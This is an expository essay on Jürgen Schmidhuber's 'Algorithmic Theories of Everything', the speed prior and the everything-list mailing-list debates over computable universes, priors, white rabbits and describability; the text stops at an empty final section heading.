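# Schmidhuber's "Algorithmic Theories of Everything" and the speed prior: the debate on the everything-list

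## The mailing list and the idea of computing every universe, 1997 to 1999

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) is a fifty-page paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He treats the entire history of our universe as a string of bits and asks how probable each possible history is before any observation. He assumes that a finite program can describe the answer. His preferred answer, the speed prior, gives higher probability to universes that are quicker to compute. Schmidhuber announced the paper in November 2000 on the everything-list, an email discussion group whose members had been arguing about the same question for almost three years, and he defended it there. The subject lies between philosophy and algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

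Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, started the list on 15 January 1998. He had been discussing related ideas on the extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of far-future technology, when another member posted a link to a paper that Schmidhuber had published the year before. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, found its ideas "both similar and complementary" to those of the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who had argued that every mathematical structure exists. Schmidhuber and Tegmark had not cited each other. Dai wasn't sure the extropians list was the right place to continue the discussion, and less than four hours later he invited its members to a new list.

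The invitation, Dai's *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), proposed "discussion of the idea that all possible universes exist" and suggested five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What is a reasonable prior for the universe I am in (the probability I give each candidate before looking), and how should it change after I look? Why do we believe that the past and future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past? Should we expect, before observing anything, that the universe has many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How should we predict the future and "postdict" the past? Dai suggested reading Tegmark's paper, Schmidhuber's work, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the Doomsday argument (an attempt to use one's place in the order of births to estimate how long humanity will last).

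### The Great Programmer

Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) begins with a creation story. Long ago, a "Great Programmer" wrote a program that runs all possible universes on a Big Computer. "Possible" here means computable, so time in each universe moves in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The states, written one after another, form a finite or endless string of 0s and 1s that records the universe's whole history. (Schmidhuber puts a comma between states as a third symbol, so his formulas have threes where the ones below have twos.) The Big Computer is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Programs are finite strings, so the Great Programmer can put them all in a numbered list.

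Many programs on the list never stop, so a programmer who waited for the first to finish might never start the second. Dovetailing solves this problem. The first program gets every second step of the machine, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program number $k$ therefore gets a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the steps. Program 20 advances only about once in a million steps, but the machine eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants of universe 20 can't notice the delay, because their clocks are part of the computation. Schmidhuber's Great Programmer has unlimited time, so the inefficiency doesn't matter. Schmidhuber later replaced this schedule with a faster one, called FAST.

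Schmidhuber says that computing all the universes takes less information than computing just one, even if the aim is to explain only that one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string is incompressible, or algorithmically random, if no program appreciably shorter than the string outputs it. Simple counting proves that almost all strings are incompressible. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. For $c = 20$, that is fewer than one string in a million. A typical universe, computed alone, therefore needs a program about as long as its own history. The dovetailing program that computes them all is short, and its length stays the same however long the histories grow.

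This matters for physics because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what happens next, and whichever outcome occurs adds information that the laws don't contain. If that noise is truly random, a program for our universe alone has to list every bit of it. A program for all universes doesn't, because it runs every version of the noise, and it produces the branching worlds of Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation as a by-product. Schmidhuber also allows that the noise may be pseudorandom, meaning that it looks random but comes from a short program nobody has found.

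### White rabbits

A machine that computes every universe also computes universes in which the laws of physics hold until some moment and then fail, so that rabbits, for example, start to fly. List members called such events white rabbits or flying rabbits. One message, *WR/Induction failure problem*, uses the terms "induction failure" and "dragon universes" for the problem. The problem is serious because, if everything exists, the worlds that have been lawful so far but are about to stop vastly outnumber those that will stay lawful.

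Schmidhuber's own paper has the arithmetic. Take any history up to now and ask about the next $m$ bits. There are $2^m$ possible continuations, and the counting argument applies to them even if the program gets the past for free: nearly all of them have no shorter description than themselves, which means that the past tells nothing about them. Someone who thinks each continuation equally likely should expect noise a moment from now. It doesn't come. So either the absurd worlds don't exist, or they count for less, and a list devoted to the idea that everything exists had to look into the second possibility. (Strictly equal shares were never available anyway. As Schmidhuber later pointed out against Tegmark, one can't give infinitely many structures the same nonzero probability.)

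The obvious candidate for unequal shares was a distribution that Ray Solomonoff had devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Feed a universal machine with coin tosses in place of a program and see what it prints. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

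$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum includes each program once, and a program's length counts only the bits that the machine $U$ reads. The 1997 paper uses a similar sum, restricted to programs that print exactly $x$ and halt. In that version, the shortest program alone provably accounts for the whole sum, up to a constant factor. When other list members wanted to add up all the ways of computing a world, Schmidhuber (1999) used this result in *Re: delayed reply* to argue that one program per universe is essentially enough.

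The program lengths in this example are made up but reasonable. To print 1,000 ones, the machine needs only an instruction to print ones forever, which might take 40 bits. If the 700th bit must be a 0, the program also needs that position and an instruction to flip the bit, which might take another 30 bits. For the record of 1,000 coin tosses, almost certainly no program is shorter than a 20-bit instruction to copy what follows, plus the tosses themselves.

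| String of 1,000 bits | Shortest program | Solomonoff weight | Chance from fair tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | about 40 bits | $2^{-40}\approx10^{-12}$ | $10^{-301}$ |
| All ones except a 0 in place 700 | about 70 bits | $2^{-70}\approx10^{-21}$ | $10^{-301}$ |
| One particular record of coin tosses | about 1,020 bits | $2^{-1020}\approx10^{-307}$ | $10^{-301}$ |

The middle row is the white rabbit, a lapse in an otherwise lawful world, and it costs a factor of about a billion.

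In June, Dai (1998) listed this prior in *possibilities for I and Q* as one way to weight the momentary states of observers. In August, the programmer Hal Finney applied it to universes in a post to the extropians list, *Re: Doomsday Example*. Finney (1998) reasoned that a universe with an extra hundred rocks is more complex and therefore less likely from the start.

### Standish's "don't care" bits

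Russell Standish, who directed a supercomputing unit at the University of New South Wales, reached the same weights without mentioning coin-fed machines. In *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, Standish (1999) proposed on 14 July that every string is infinite. A world fixes the first $n$ bits, and the rest are "don't care" bits, free to take any value. The measure (the weight each world has relative to the others) is spread evenly over the infinite strings. Half of it falls on strings that begin with 1, a quarter on those that begin with 10, and a share of $2^{-n}$ on those that begin with any given $n$ bits. A world that fixes ten bits therefore has about a million times the measure of one that fixes thirty. The collection of all strings fixes no bits, so it has measure 1 and contains no information.

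This approach is attractive because it doesn't have to assume a preference for simplicity. The measure is uniform, and simple worlds are more probable because more strings realise them. Standish concluded that we should expect simple physical laws and a long evolution leading up to conscious beings. In technical terms, such a world has low Kolmogorov complexity and high logical depth, meaning that a short program produces it but takes many steps to do so.

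There is a gap here, though, because something has to determine where the fixed bits end and what sort of world they fix. In Solomonoff's set-up the machine determines both, since the fixed bits are the program and the "don't care" bits are the part of the tape that the machine never reads. Standish didn't want to restrict the ensemble to programs for a Turing machine. He thought that information could exist without computation, and said he would be happy to be proven wrong. But "low Kolmogorov complexity" has no meaning until someone specifies a machine, and $n$ has no definite value without a machine or some other interpreter. By November Standish had written the idea up as a paper on Occam's razor. In the abstract, which he posted in *Re: White Rabbits and QM* (1999), he claimed that we should find ourselves in a world with the least information compatible with the anthropic principle,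 the requirement that any world we observe must be able to contain us.

### The October 1999 exchange

Schmidhuber drew much the same conclusion, and in October 1999 other members looked for flaws in it in a thread called *Turing vs math*. Bruno Marchal (1999), a Brussels researcher with his own theory of minds as computations, quoted Schmidhuber's statement of it on 21 October in *Re: Turing vs math*: "you are in the simplest universe compatible with your existence." By this reasoning, a world where lambs start attacking lions is less probable because it seems to need more information than the few laws behind normal animal evolution, and the same is true of a world with flying rabbits. Marchal thought the argument about short programs was probably correct, but he doubted that "being in a universe" has a clear meaning when the same state of mind occurs in infinitely many computations. Schmidhuber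 repeated his claim in his 2000 paper and referred readers to two messages in the list's archive.

Finney objected more directly that the Great Programmer's own program is one of the shortest. If short programs get the most weight, we most likely live in the output of the dovetailer, which contains every flying rabbit. Christopher Maloney didn't see this as a problem. In *Re: Turing vs math*, Maloney (1999) replied that the whole appeal was getting everything from no information, and that he distrusted ad hoc rules for excluding some universes.

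In *Re: Turing vs math*, Schmidhuber (1999) replied on 25 October that the only programs to count are those that compute your universe "AND NOTHING ELSE". He denied that this rule was ad hoc. Kolmogorov complexity works the same way. His example was pi, whose binary digits, he said, contain every finite string somewhere (plausible, though nobody had proved it). That doesn't make every string simple, because it takes bits to specify where in pi the string occurs.

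Dai had already proposed a repair along these lines, which Finney's message of 24 October 1999 explains and endorses. Charge each structure for two programs, one that generates a universe and one that finds the structure inside it. Suppose the dovetailer $d$ generates everything and a second program $q$ picks out the history $x$. Together they form a program for $x$, so

$$K(x)\le|d|+|q|+\text{constant}.$$

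Since $d$ is short, going through the dovetailer can't make $q$ much shorter than the best program for $x$ alone. This agrees with Schmidhuber's rule for whole universes, but it may not for a mind. Finney pointed out that a longer program for a small universe, of which the mind is a large part, could contribute more than a short program for an enormous universe in which the mind is hard to find.

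To Maloney, Schmidhuber replied that producing everything is no help with prediction. Anyone who has seen the past and wants odds on the future needs Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{past+future}\mid\text{past})=\frac{P(\text{past+future})}{P(\text{past})},$$

and the top line is a prior on complete histories. Go back to the table. Someone who has seen 699 ones and wonders about the next 301 bits is comparing its first two rows. The unbroken run beats the lapse at place 700 by a billion to one, and it beats all 301 possible single lapses put together by more than three million to one.

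That calculation depends heavily on the orderly past. Before any observation, the copying instruction gives the $2^{1000}$ possible strings a joint weight of $2^{-20}$, nearly all of it on disorderly strings. This is far more than the $2^{-40}$ for the string of ones, so disorder as a whole isn't rare under this prior. It becomes less probable than order once there is a regular record to account for, because only a tiny part of its weight lies on strings that match the record.

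Schmidhuber added that the anthropic principle can't do this alone, since many complex universes start like ours and then become irregular, and he claimed that "every new day brings a new confirmation". These confirmations are weak support for his view, because a physicist who believes in a single lawful universe also predicts the absence of rabbits. James Higgo (1999) objected in *RE: Turing vs math* that our universe does become irregular in most of its branches, but that we don't experience those because we die in them. That might explain why we don't see lethal irregularities, but it doesn't explain why we don't see harmless ones, such as a rabbit flying past the window.

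Finney also worried about the choice of machine. One can build a universal machine with a flying-rabbit universe wired into it, so that a very short program produces that universe. Schmidhuber answered that such a machine would need millions of internal states, whereas the smallest universal machines need about ten, and that even on it almost all universes would keep nearly the same shortest programs. This follows from the invariance theorem, which says that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't quite resolve the objection. A constant of 1,000 bits is a factor of $2^{1000}$ in probability, and Finney was asking about one particular pair, our universe and a flying-rabbit universe, which could well be among the exceptions. Ruling out the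 rigged machine requires the extra assumption, which most people would accept, that a machine with ten states is a more natural standard than one with millions. Maloney, who had accepted the dovetailer, admitted that this had bothered him for some time.

In his message of 25 October, Schmidhuber did not answer Finney's remaining point. No algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary string, so no machine can calculate these weights exactly. Yet we encounter probabilities every day, and Finney found it at least a bit paradoxical that something should in effect be computing uncomputable numbers. Maloney replied that probabilities can exist without anyone or anything working them out. That is reasonable for probabilities in general, but it fits poorly with a theory in which everything real is the output of a computer.

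## The 2000 paper and the dispute over worlds that cannot be described, November 2000 to February 2001

Finney had complained in 1999 that something in Schmidhuber's theory would have to compute uncomputable numbers. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* offers an answer by loosening the meaning of "compute". A program no longer has to finish. Each digit of its output only has to stop changing eventually, and nobody has to know when it has. The Solomonoff weights are computable in this sense, by running every program and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to the total for $x$ whenever the output of a program $p$ turns out to begin with $x$.

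The first version of the paper is dated 30 November 2000. Schmidhuber (2000) outlined its theorems to the list on 6 December in a message titled *on formally describable universes and measures*. Half of the paper ignores running time and later became a journal article, *Hierarchies of generalized Kolmogorov complexities and nonenumerable universal measures* (2002). The other half introduces the speed prior.

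### Output that can change

A history is formally describable if some finite program outputs that history and nothing else, revising each bit only finitely often. The program may run forever. Schmidhuber compares three kinds of machine, which differ only in how they can change bits they have already printed. A monotone machine can add bits at the end but can't edit. An enumerable output machine (EOM) can replace its output, but only with a string that comes later in lexicographic (dictionary) order, with 0 before 1. A general Turing machine (GTM) can edit freely.

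The halting sequence has 1 as its $n$th bit if program number $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every $n$, whether program $n$ halts. A monotone machine can't print a 0, because the program might halt later and the machine can't change what it has printed. An EOM can print a 0 for each program, run all the programs by dovetailing, and change a 0 to 1 when its program halts. Each bit changes at most once, so the sequence is describable. A universe whose apparent noise is this sequence is also describable, even though no machine can print its history without corrections.

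Gregory Chaitin's number Omega is the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses halts:

$$\Omega=\sum_{p\text{ halts}}2^{-|p|}$$

An EOM can run all programs and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total each time a program $p$ halts, so the total rises towards Omega. Individual digits can change from 1 to 0. For example, if the total is 0.0111 and a four-bit program halts, the new total is 0.1000. An EOM allows this because the whole string has still moved later in lexicographic order. The first $n$ digits after the point form a binary integer that never decreases and can't exceed $2^n-1$, so they change fewer than $2^n$ times and then stay fixed.

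No halting program can supply these digits for every $n$, because they would solve the halting problem. Given the first $n$ digits, one could run all programs until the total reached the value of those digits. Any program of up to $n$ bits that was still running would then never halt, since its halting would push the total past Omega. On a monotone machine, therefore, the first million digits need a program of about a million bits, whereas on an EOM they need only a fixed routine and about thirty bits to state the number one million.

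GTMs can compress some strings even further than EOMs can. Schmidhuber proved that for every $n$ there is a string that a GTM can output from a program whose length grows only like $\log n$, while an EOM needs a program of about $n$ bits. He describes such strings as "more random" than Omega. However, a GTM's output may keep changing forever, whereas an EOM's always settles. No GTM can tell in general which programs' outputs never settle, even if it may change its answer finitely many times.

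### From descriptions to probabilities

Schmidhuber assumes that the prior is describable too. A single program, given any finite beginning of a history, must output a series of estimates that converges to the probability of that beginning. There are countably many programs (they fit in a numbered list) but uncountably many priors, so this assumption excludes nearly all priors.

The prior then determines where an observer should expect to be. Let $h(y)=1$ if universe $y$ contains you and 0 otherwise. For any universe $x$ that does contain you, Bayes' rule gives

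$$P(x\mid\text{you exist})=\frac{P(x)}{\sum_{z:\,h(z)=1}P(z)}.$$

The denominator is the same for all of them, so your chance of being in $x$ is proportional to $P(x)$. If only three universes contain you and their priors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the chances are a half, a quarter and a quarter. Because $h$ records only whether you are there, a universe with a thousand copies of you gets no more weight than a universe with one.

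The main theorem of this half is that, under any describable prior, a history without a short description has a low probability. Each history can be given its own segment of a line of length one, with the segment as long as the history's probability. A history with probability 1/1000 then has a segment of length 1/1000, which contains some binary fraction of about ten digits. A GTM can take those digits, keep redrawing the segments as its estimates of the prior improve, and output the history whose segment contains the fraction. The digits, a few bits to say how many there are, and the program for the prior together describe the history, so every probable history has a short description. For the distribution produced by an EOM with coin-toss input, Schmidhuber's bounds are quite tight. If the shortest EOM program for $x$ has $K$ bits, the probability of $x$ is at least $2^{-K}$ and at most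 a constant times $K^2\,2^{-K}$. With $K=1000$, the factor $K^2$ is only about $2^{20}$.

The program for the prior is part of that description, so the theorem is informative only if the prior is simple. A describable prior can give probability 1 to a single messy history of a million bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program for that prior is itself about a million bits long.

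Which simple prior, then? Ideally it would be *universal* for some class of priors, meaning that it never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of what any other member of the class gives it. Someone who uses a universal prior can be wrong about the true one and lose only a constant factor. Schmidhuber constructed one for what he called cumulatively enumerable measures, or CEMs. A measure is a CEM if a program can approximate, from below, the total probability of all strings from $x$ onwards in lexicographic order. The probability of $x$ itself is the difference between two such totals, so estimates of it can go down as well as up. He showed how to list all the CEMs, $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, and mixed them:

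$$\mu_0(x)=\sum_n\frac{\mu_n(x)}{n(n+1)}$$

The weights add up to 1, and $\mu_0$ gives every string at least 1/110 of the probability that the tenth measure gives it. The mixture is also a CEM. Up to a constant factor, it equals the probability that an EOM with coin-toss input prints something beginning with $x$, so it is Solomonoff's construction on a machine that can revise its output upwards. Coin tosses produce the finite EOM program for Omega with some fixed probability, so $\mu_0$ gives the first $n$ digits of Omega at least a fixed positive probability, however large $n$ is, whereas the Solomonoff prior gives them roughly $2^{-n}$.

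One might hope for a universal member of the widest class, all describable priors. Marcus Hutter, after a discussion with Schmidhuber in Munich in August 2000, proved that there isn't one. Suppose $P$ were universal. Number the finite strings and cut the list into blocks, with at least $2n$ strings in block $n$. In each block, find the string to which $P$ gives the least, and let a new prior $Q$ give it $n$ times as much. The least probable of $2n$ strings has at most $1/2n$ of the block's total, so $Q$ uses at most half of what $P$ used there. But $Q$ exceeds $P$ by a factor of $n$ in block $n$, and so no fixed fraction will do. (The spare half has a purpose. Estimates of $P$ keep changing, so the choice of "least probable" might never settle. Hutter kept each choice until it was out by a factor of two.)

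Hutter's later paper *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* includes a similar result at a lower level of computability. It concerns semimeasures, which are measures whose probabilities may add up to less than one. No semimeasure that a halting program can estimate to any required accuracy dominates all the computable measures. Assuming that the prior is describable therefore does not determine which prior to use, or even provide a natural default.

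### A theory that fits in a book

On 8 February 2001 Schmidhuber put the philosophical case for algorithmic theories of everything (TOEs) to the list in *Algorithmic TOEs vs Nonalgorithmic TOEs* (2001). An algorithmic TOE admits only histories that a finite program can describe and only probabilities that a program can approximate. A theory that assumes as many possible futures as there are real numbers is nonalgorithmic. Schmidhuber preferred the algorithmic kind because it is simpler and there is no evidence that it is too simple. He thought the difference in simplicity was one of kind, because a finite book can completely describe an algorithmic TOE but not a nonalgorithmic one. He sided with those who hold that "things one cannot describe do not exist", which rules out most real numbers and all infinite random strings. He concluded that everyone should ignore nonalgorithmic theories from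 then on.

This would rule out Standish's ensemble of all infinite strings, almost none of which are describable, and the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which outcomes are truly random.

John Mikes asked the same day whether people wouldn't have to be omniscient before they could write an equation for everything. The objection doesn't work against priors, since people use a prior to assign odds when they don't know the answer. It has more force against the restriction to describable worlds, which is an advance claim about everything that exists.

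The book argument also proves less than Schmidhuber wanted. "Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, forever" is a complete theory of a coin-tossing universe, and it fits on one line. Its possible futures are as numerous as the real numbers, so it counts as nonalgorithmic. Yet its probabilities are easy to compute, because any particular run of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. No book can hold the endless record of how the coins actually fell. Schmidhuber's paper makes this distinction between strings that are "collectively describable", of which there are uncountably many, and the countably many that are individually describable. He could insist that a theory of everything must include the record, but that is a standard for theories, and a world might not meet it.

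Another example in the paper shows that a book can define something no program can converge to. It is the infinite list that gives, for each finite string in order, the length of the shortest GTM program that outputs it. Schmidhuber proved that no GTM program converges to this list. If one did, a short program could use it to pick out a string that has no short program. Each entry is a whole number, so it is describable, but the whole list is not. A strict constructivist, who accepts only objects that one can construct, may reply that the list doesn't exist. Anyone else will take the theorem to be about a definite list that has no formal description.

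Every record is finite, and a program can print any finite record, so no observation could show that a history is indescribable. We would lack such evidence whether or not our world was describable. The remaining argument for describable worlds is Occam's razor, to which Schmidhuber had appealed in March 1999, when someone asked why the universe should be the natural numbers and not the reals. He answered that the reals are not the simplest thing compatible with what we know. That is a respectable reason to work with describable worlds, but a weak one for saying that the others don't exist.

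Describability alone does not make flying rabbits unlikely, although Schmidhuber also claimed that it does. The prior "toss a coin $10^{100}$ times, then print zeros forever" is a counterexample. A short program computes it, and every history it allows has a finite description, but an observer living through the first $10^{100}$ bits should expect noise at every step, however regular the past has been. The theorem about short descriptions still holds because no single history is probable, but the disorderly histories together have nearly all the weight. Making the rabbits rare requires a further assumption, such as that the prior comes from a universal machine with random input.

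### Oracles and infinite registers

The next day another list member objected that nobody had proved Turing machines to be the most powerful model of computation. "Somewhat unsatisfactory" models that could do more already existed. A machine with an oracle (a built-in source of answers) for the digits of Omega can solve the halting problem. So can a machine whose registers hold exact real numbers, if it can put infinitely many results into one register in a single step and then test whether the register is zero.

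Schmidhuber replied that his theory already covered Omega, since GTMs can compute it in the limit. The halting problem is "weakly decidable" because a program can print "no" and change its answer if the halt occurs. After some finite time the answer will be right and stay right, though you won't know when. The same goes for whether number theory is consistent. He said that real-valued registers don't let a machine compute more than a GTM can, as long as their contents are finite at every finite step.

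The reply works for a halting oracle. Chernov and Schmidhuber later noted the well-known result that a function on whole numbers is computable in the limit exactly when an ordinary machine with a halting oracle can compute it. But the objector had mentioned "various oracles", and an oracle that could tell which GTM programs never converge would answer a question that Schmidhuber had proved no GTM can answer. On registers, the proviso excludes the objector's machine, which holds an infinite expansion all at once. If such a machine can use the result of one infinite search inside another, it can compute things that GTMs cannot. Nobody has built one, and Schmidhuber can fairly say that physics gives no reason to expect one. His stronger statement, that GTMs are "the ultimate in computability", is a definition of what he was willing to count as computable.

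### What the axioms pin down

Mathematicians usually claim to have described the real numbers with a few axioms. Schmidhuber denied this, citing the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. The theorem, as Suber states it in *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem*, is that a first-order theory that has a model has one with a countable domain. A model is a collection of objects of which the axioms are true, and in a first-order theory "all" and "some" range over those objects and not over arbitrary sets of them. So even axioms that prove the reals uncountable are true of some countable collection. The apparent paradox goes away because, inside that collection, "uncountable" means only that the collection contains no complete numbered list of its "reals", although such a list exists outside it. Schmidhuber concluded that the continuum is a vague idea without a formal anchor.

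The theorem is sound, but two things weaken the conclusion. One is that second-order axioms, which quantify over arbitrary sets of numbers, characterise the reals uniquely. A sceptic will say that "arbitrary sets" already assumes the continuum, and neither side can compel the other to agree. The other, more awkward for Schmidhuber, is that first-order axioms don't characterise the natural numbers uniquely either. They also allow models with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. Formal describability depends on the natural numbers, since each bit must change only *finitely* often. Someone who rejects the continuum because first-order axioms can't characterise it uniquely should be equally worried about the meaning of "finite".

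The argument came up on the list again in 2006, when Saibal Mitra claimed that uncountable sets don't exist in first-order logic. Marchal answered that uncountability is relative to a model but uncomputability is absolute. Monroe gives another reply in *how would a physicist know that we are not living in a Skolem hull?*, from a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Monroe argues that a physicist's theory is about the points of space, not the points in some model. On this view, if the theory proves that every numbered list of points leaves one out, then every such list does leave out a point, and it makes no sense to ask whether that point is "in our universe".

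### Does a list of prefixes describe the continuum?

Marchal, the list's most persistent defender of the continuum, had been arguing with Schmidhuber about it since before the February thread. They disagreed about a simple program that prints 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, then all three-bit strings, and so on. In time it prints every finite beginning, or prefix, of every real number between 0 and 1. Marchal said it therefore generates all the reals. Schmidhuber called this nonsense because the program's outputs are countable. On 27 January Marchal granted that the program doesn't enumerate the reals, and said that by "generate" he meant only that it prints each real's prefixes in succession.

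Schmidhuber had made the decisive technical point in 1999, that every prefix of a real number is also a prefix of some fraction. For example, 0.1011 begins infinitely many random sequences, but it also begins 0.1011000... The program's output would therefore be the same if only fractions existed. The list of prefixes describes the continuum only once someone adds the instruction to take every infinite path through it, and the two sides disagree about what "every" covers. A finite book can contain that instruction, but whether the instruction refers to uncountably many things is the Löwenheim-Skolem question again.

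Marchal wanted the whole set because of a thought experiment about persons. If a digital copy of you would be you, and someone destroys you in Brussels and rebuilds you in both Washington and Moscow, you can't predict which city you will see. Marchal held that delays before the rebuilding make no difference to you, because you can't feel them. A machine that dovetails through all programs will rebuild your present state again and again throughout its endless run, so your uncertainty must range over all the infinite computations that pass through that state, which are as numerous as the reals. Schmidhuber rejected the step about delays on 20 February. He argued that if the probability of a reconstruction depends on when or where it happens, then so do your expectations, whether or not you can feel the delay. He added that any past is finite, so the record of someone duplicated many times is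 at worst incompressible and never uncomputable.

Schmidhuber had also asked why anyone should assume the existence of something we can't describe even in principle. Marchal answered that if he fell out of a plane, he would believe he was going to land somewhere without being able to say where. The comparison fails because the landing spot can be described in principle, by a finite set of coordinates as precise as anyone likes. Marchal's better example was a proof that some irrational number raised to an irrational power is rational. Either $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is rational, or it is irrational and raising it to the power $\sqrt2$ gives 2. The proof doesn't show which pair of numbers works, and Marchal asked whether Schmidhuber was the kind of constructivist who rejects such proofs. By his own definitions Schmidhuber could hardly be one, because he accepted that a program's answer about the consistency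 of number theory becomes final at some moment that nobody can identify.

About ten years later, Standish wondered whether he had found the main source of the disagreement. He had thought that the dovetailer ran only programs without input. If it also runs each program on every possible input, bit by bit, the histories seem to form a continuum, but only to someone who already accepts that an infinite path can be a history even if no finite program specifies it.

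The answer affects very little that anyone could observe. Under one theory, a coin is tossed forever, and almost all of its possible records are indescribable. Under another, the coin is tossed $10^{100}$ times and the rest of the record is zeros, so every possible record is describable. The two theories give identical odds on everything in the first $10^{100}$ bits.

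## The speed prior and the objections to it, December 2000 to 2002 and since

The other half of Schmidhuber's paper takes running time into account and leads to definite claims about the physical world. The speed prior implies that everything in our world that looks random follows a hidden pattern produced by a short, fast program. It also answers Finney's complaint about uncomputable weights better than output that only eventually settles, because a halting program can calculate the prior to any required accuracy.

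### Running every program in phases

The dovetailer of 1997 gave program number $k$ a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the machine's steps, which is very wasteful. About a thousand programs are shorter than ten bits, so a ten-bit program comes after roughly the thousandth place on the list and gets less than one step in $2^{1000}$. Schmidhuber replaced this schedule with FAST, adapted from a search method of Leonid Levin's, which allots time by a program's length. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 15, a ten-bit program gets 32 steps and an eleven-bit program gets 16. Phase 16 restarts them all from the beginning and runs each for twice as long. The repetition wastes little time, since each phase takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.

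Suppose a ten-bit program needs 20 steps to print $x$. Phase 14 allows it only 16, so it first succeeds in phase 15. The Levin complexity of a string gives this phase number directly, after rounding up:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\,\bigl(|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\bigr)$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Here it is $10+4.3=14.3$. FAST prints every computable string as quickly as that string's own fastest program would, except for a constant factor that does not grow with the string. For a ten-bit program the factor is in the thousands, however long the output.

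### The speed prior

Schmidhuber then made a postulate about probability. All the histories that FAST has not computed by time $t$ should have a total prior of about $1/t$. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, each should have half the weight:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}S_i(x),\qquad S_i(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x\text{ in phase }i}2^{-|p|}$$

$S_i(x)$ is Solomonoff's sum, restricted to the programs whose output in phase $i$ starts with $x$. Phases before $Kt(x)$ contribute nothing, and the weights of the remaining phases add up to at most $2\cdot2^{-Kt(x)}$. So $S(x)$ is at most about $2^{-Kt(x)}$, and a string is improbable if producing it takes a long program or a long time.

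A procedure called GUESS draws strings with these probabilities by tossing a coin:

1. Toss until heads comes up. If that takes $i$ tosses, allow $2^i$ steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Each time it asks for an input bit, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the allowance.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the allowance.

Schmidhuber proved that if some program prints the first $n$ bits of a history within $f(n)$ steps, then the share of the speed prior $S$ contributed by programs whose running time grows faster than $f(n)$ approaches zero as $n$ increases. Someone who believes in $S$ should therefore expect the continuation that gives the whole history the lowest Levin complexity.

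### The price of a random bit

On 17 December 2000 a list member objected that $S$ gives an incompressible string of $n$ bits a probability of about $2^{-2n}$, while all the other priors under discussion give it about $2^{-n}$. The member saw no reason to make random strings so much less likely, and suspected that this was why $S$ implied a pseudorandom universe.

The objector's figure is correct. The calculation assumes a string of 20 random bits, counts one step for each bit copied, and ignores the short copy instruction. GUESS halves its time allowance for each of the 20 bits it reads, so the remaining $2^i/2^{20}$ must be at least 20 steps. This requires $i$ to be at least 25, so the tosses must start with 24 tails, which has a chance of $2^{-24}$. The tosses that supply the input must also match the string, which has a chance of $2^{-20}$. The combined chance is $2^{-44}$, or about one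 in 18 trillion. Without the time limit, it would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

Schmidhuber answered the next day that this was "not quite true". He said that all his priors give vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that $S$ merely adds that the pseudorandom generator is fast. This is true of each random universe individually, but not of all of them together. For example, there are $2^{20}$ strings of 20 bits, or about a million. If each has probability $2^{-20}$, their total probability is 1, and if each has probability $2^{-44}$, the total is $2^{-24}$. In his own paper, he accepts this point for one of the slower priors, under which the most complex histories keep a non-vanishing total probability and an observer therefore has a real chance of living in one.

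Dai pressed this the same day by comparing two programs that both contain the laws of our universe. One reads the outcomes of random events from its input, and the other reads a pseudorandom generator that produces them. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 1,000 bits and the generator another 100. With no time limit, the histories with true noise have a total weight of $2^{-1000}$ and the generator's history has $2^{-1100}$, however many random events occur. Under $S$, each random event halves the total weight of the truly noisy histories. If running times are similar, the generator's history outweighs them after 200 events.

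Dai concluded that a new bit of information "should cost a factor of 2, not 4". If the factor were 4, someone could in theory work out the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf. Schmidhuber would not have found that absurd, because he wanted the universe to have a short explanation. In a list post, *Where does all the randomness come from?*, he argued that a theory is incomplete if it leaves random events unexplained, and that each new bit of a truly random history at least doubles the time needed to compute that history.

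The doubling is real, but the time is enough to compute more than one history. In phase 25 FAST prints all million random strings of 20 bits, and their total weight of $2^{-24}$ is the chance that GUESS allows a run that long. The case against true randomness therefore depends on the assumption that long runs are very unlikely. Schmidhuber supported it by saying that people are less inclined to invest in a computation the more it costs. That is a reason for the weights to fall, but not specifically as $1/t$. If the chance of reaching phase $i$ were $1/i$, the random strings would have a total weight of 1/25.

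### Other machines

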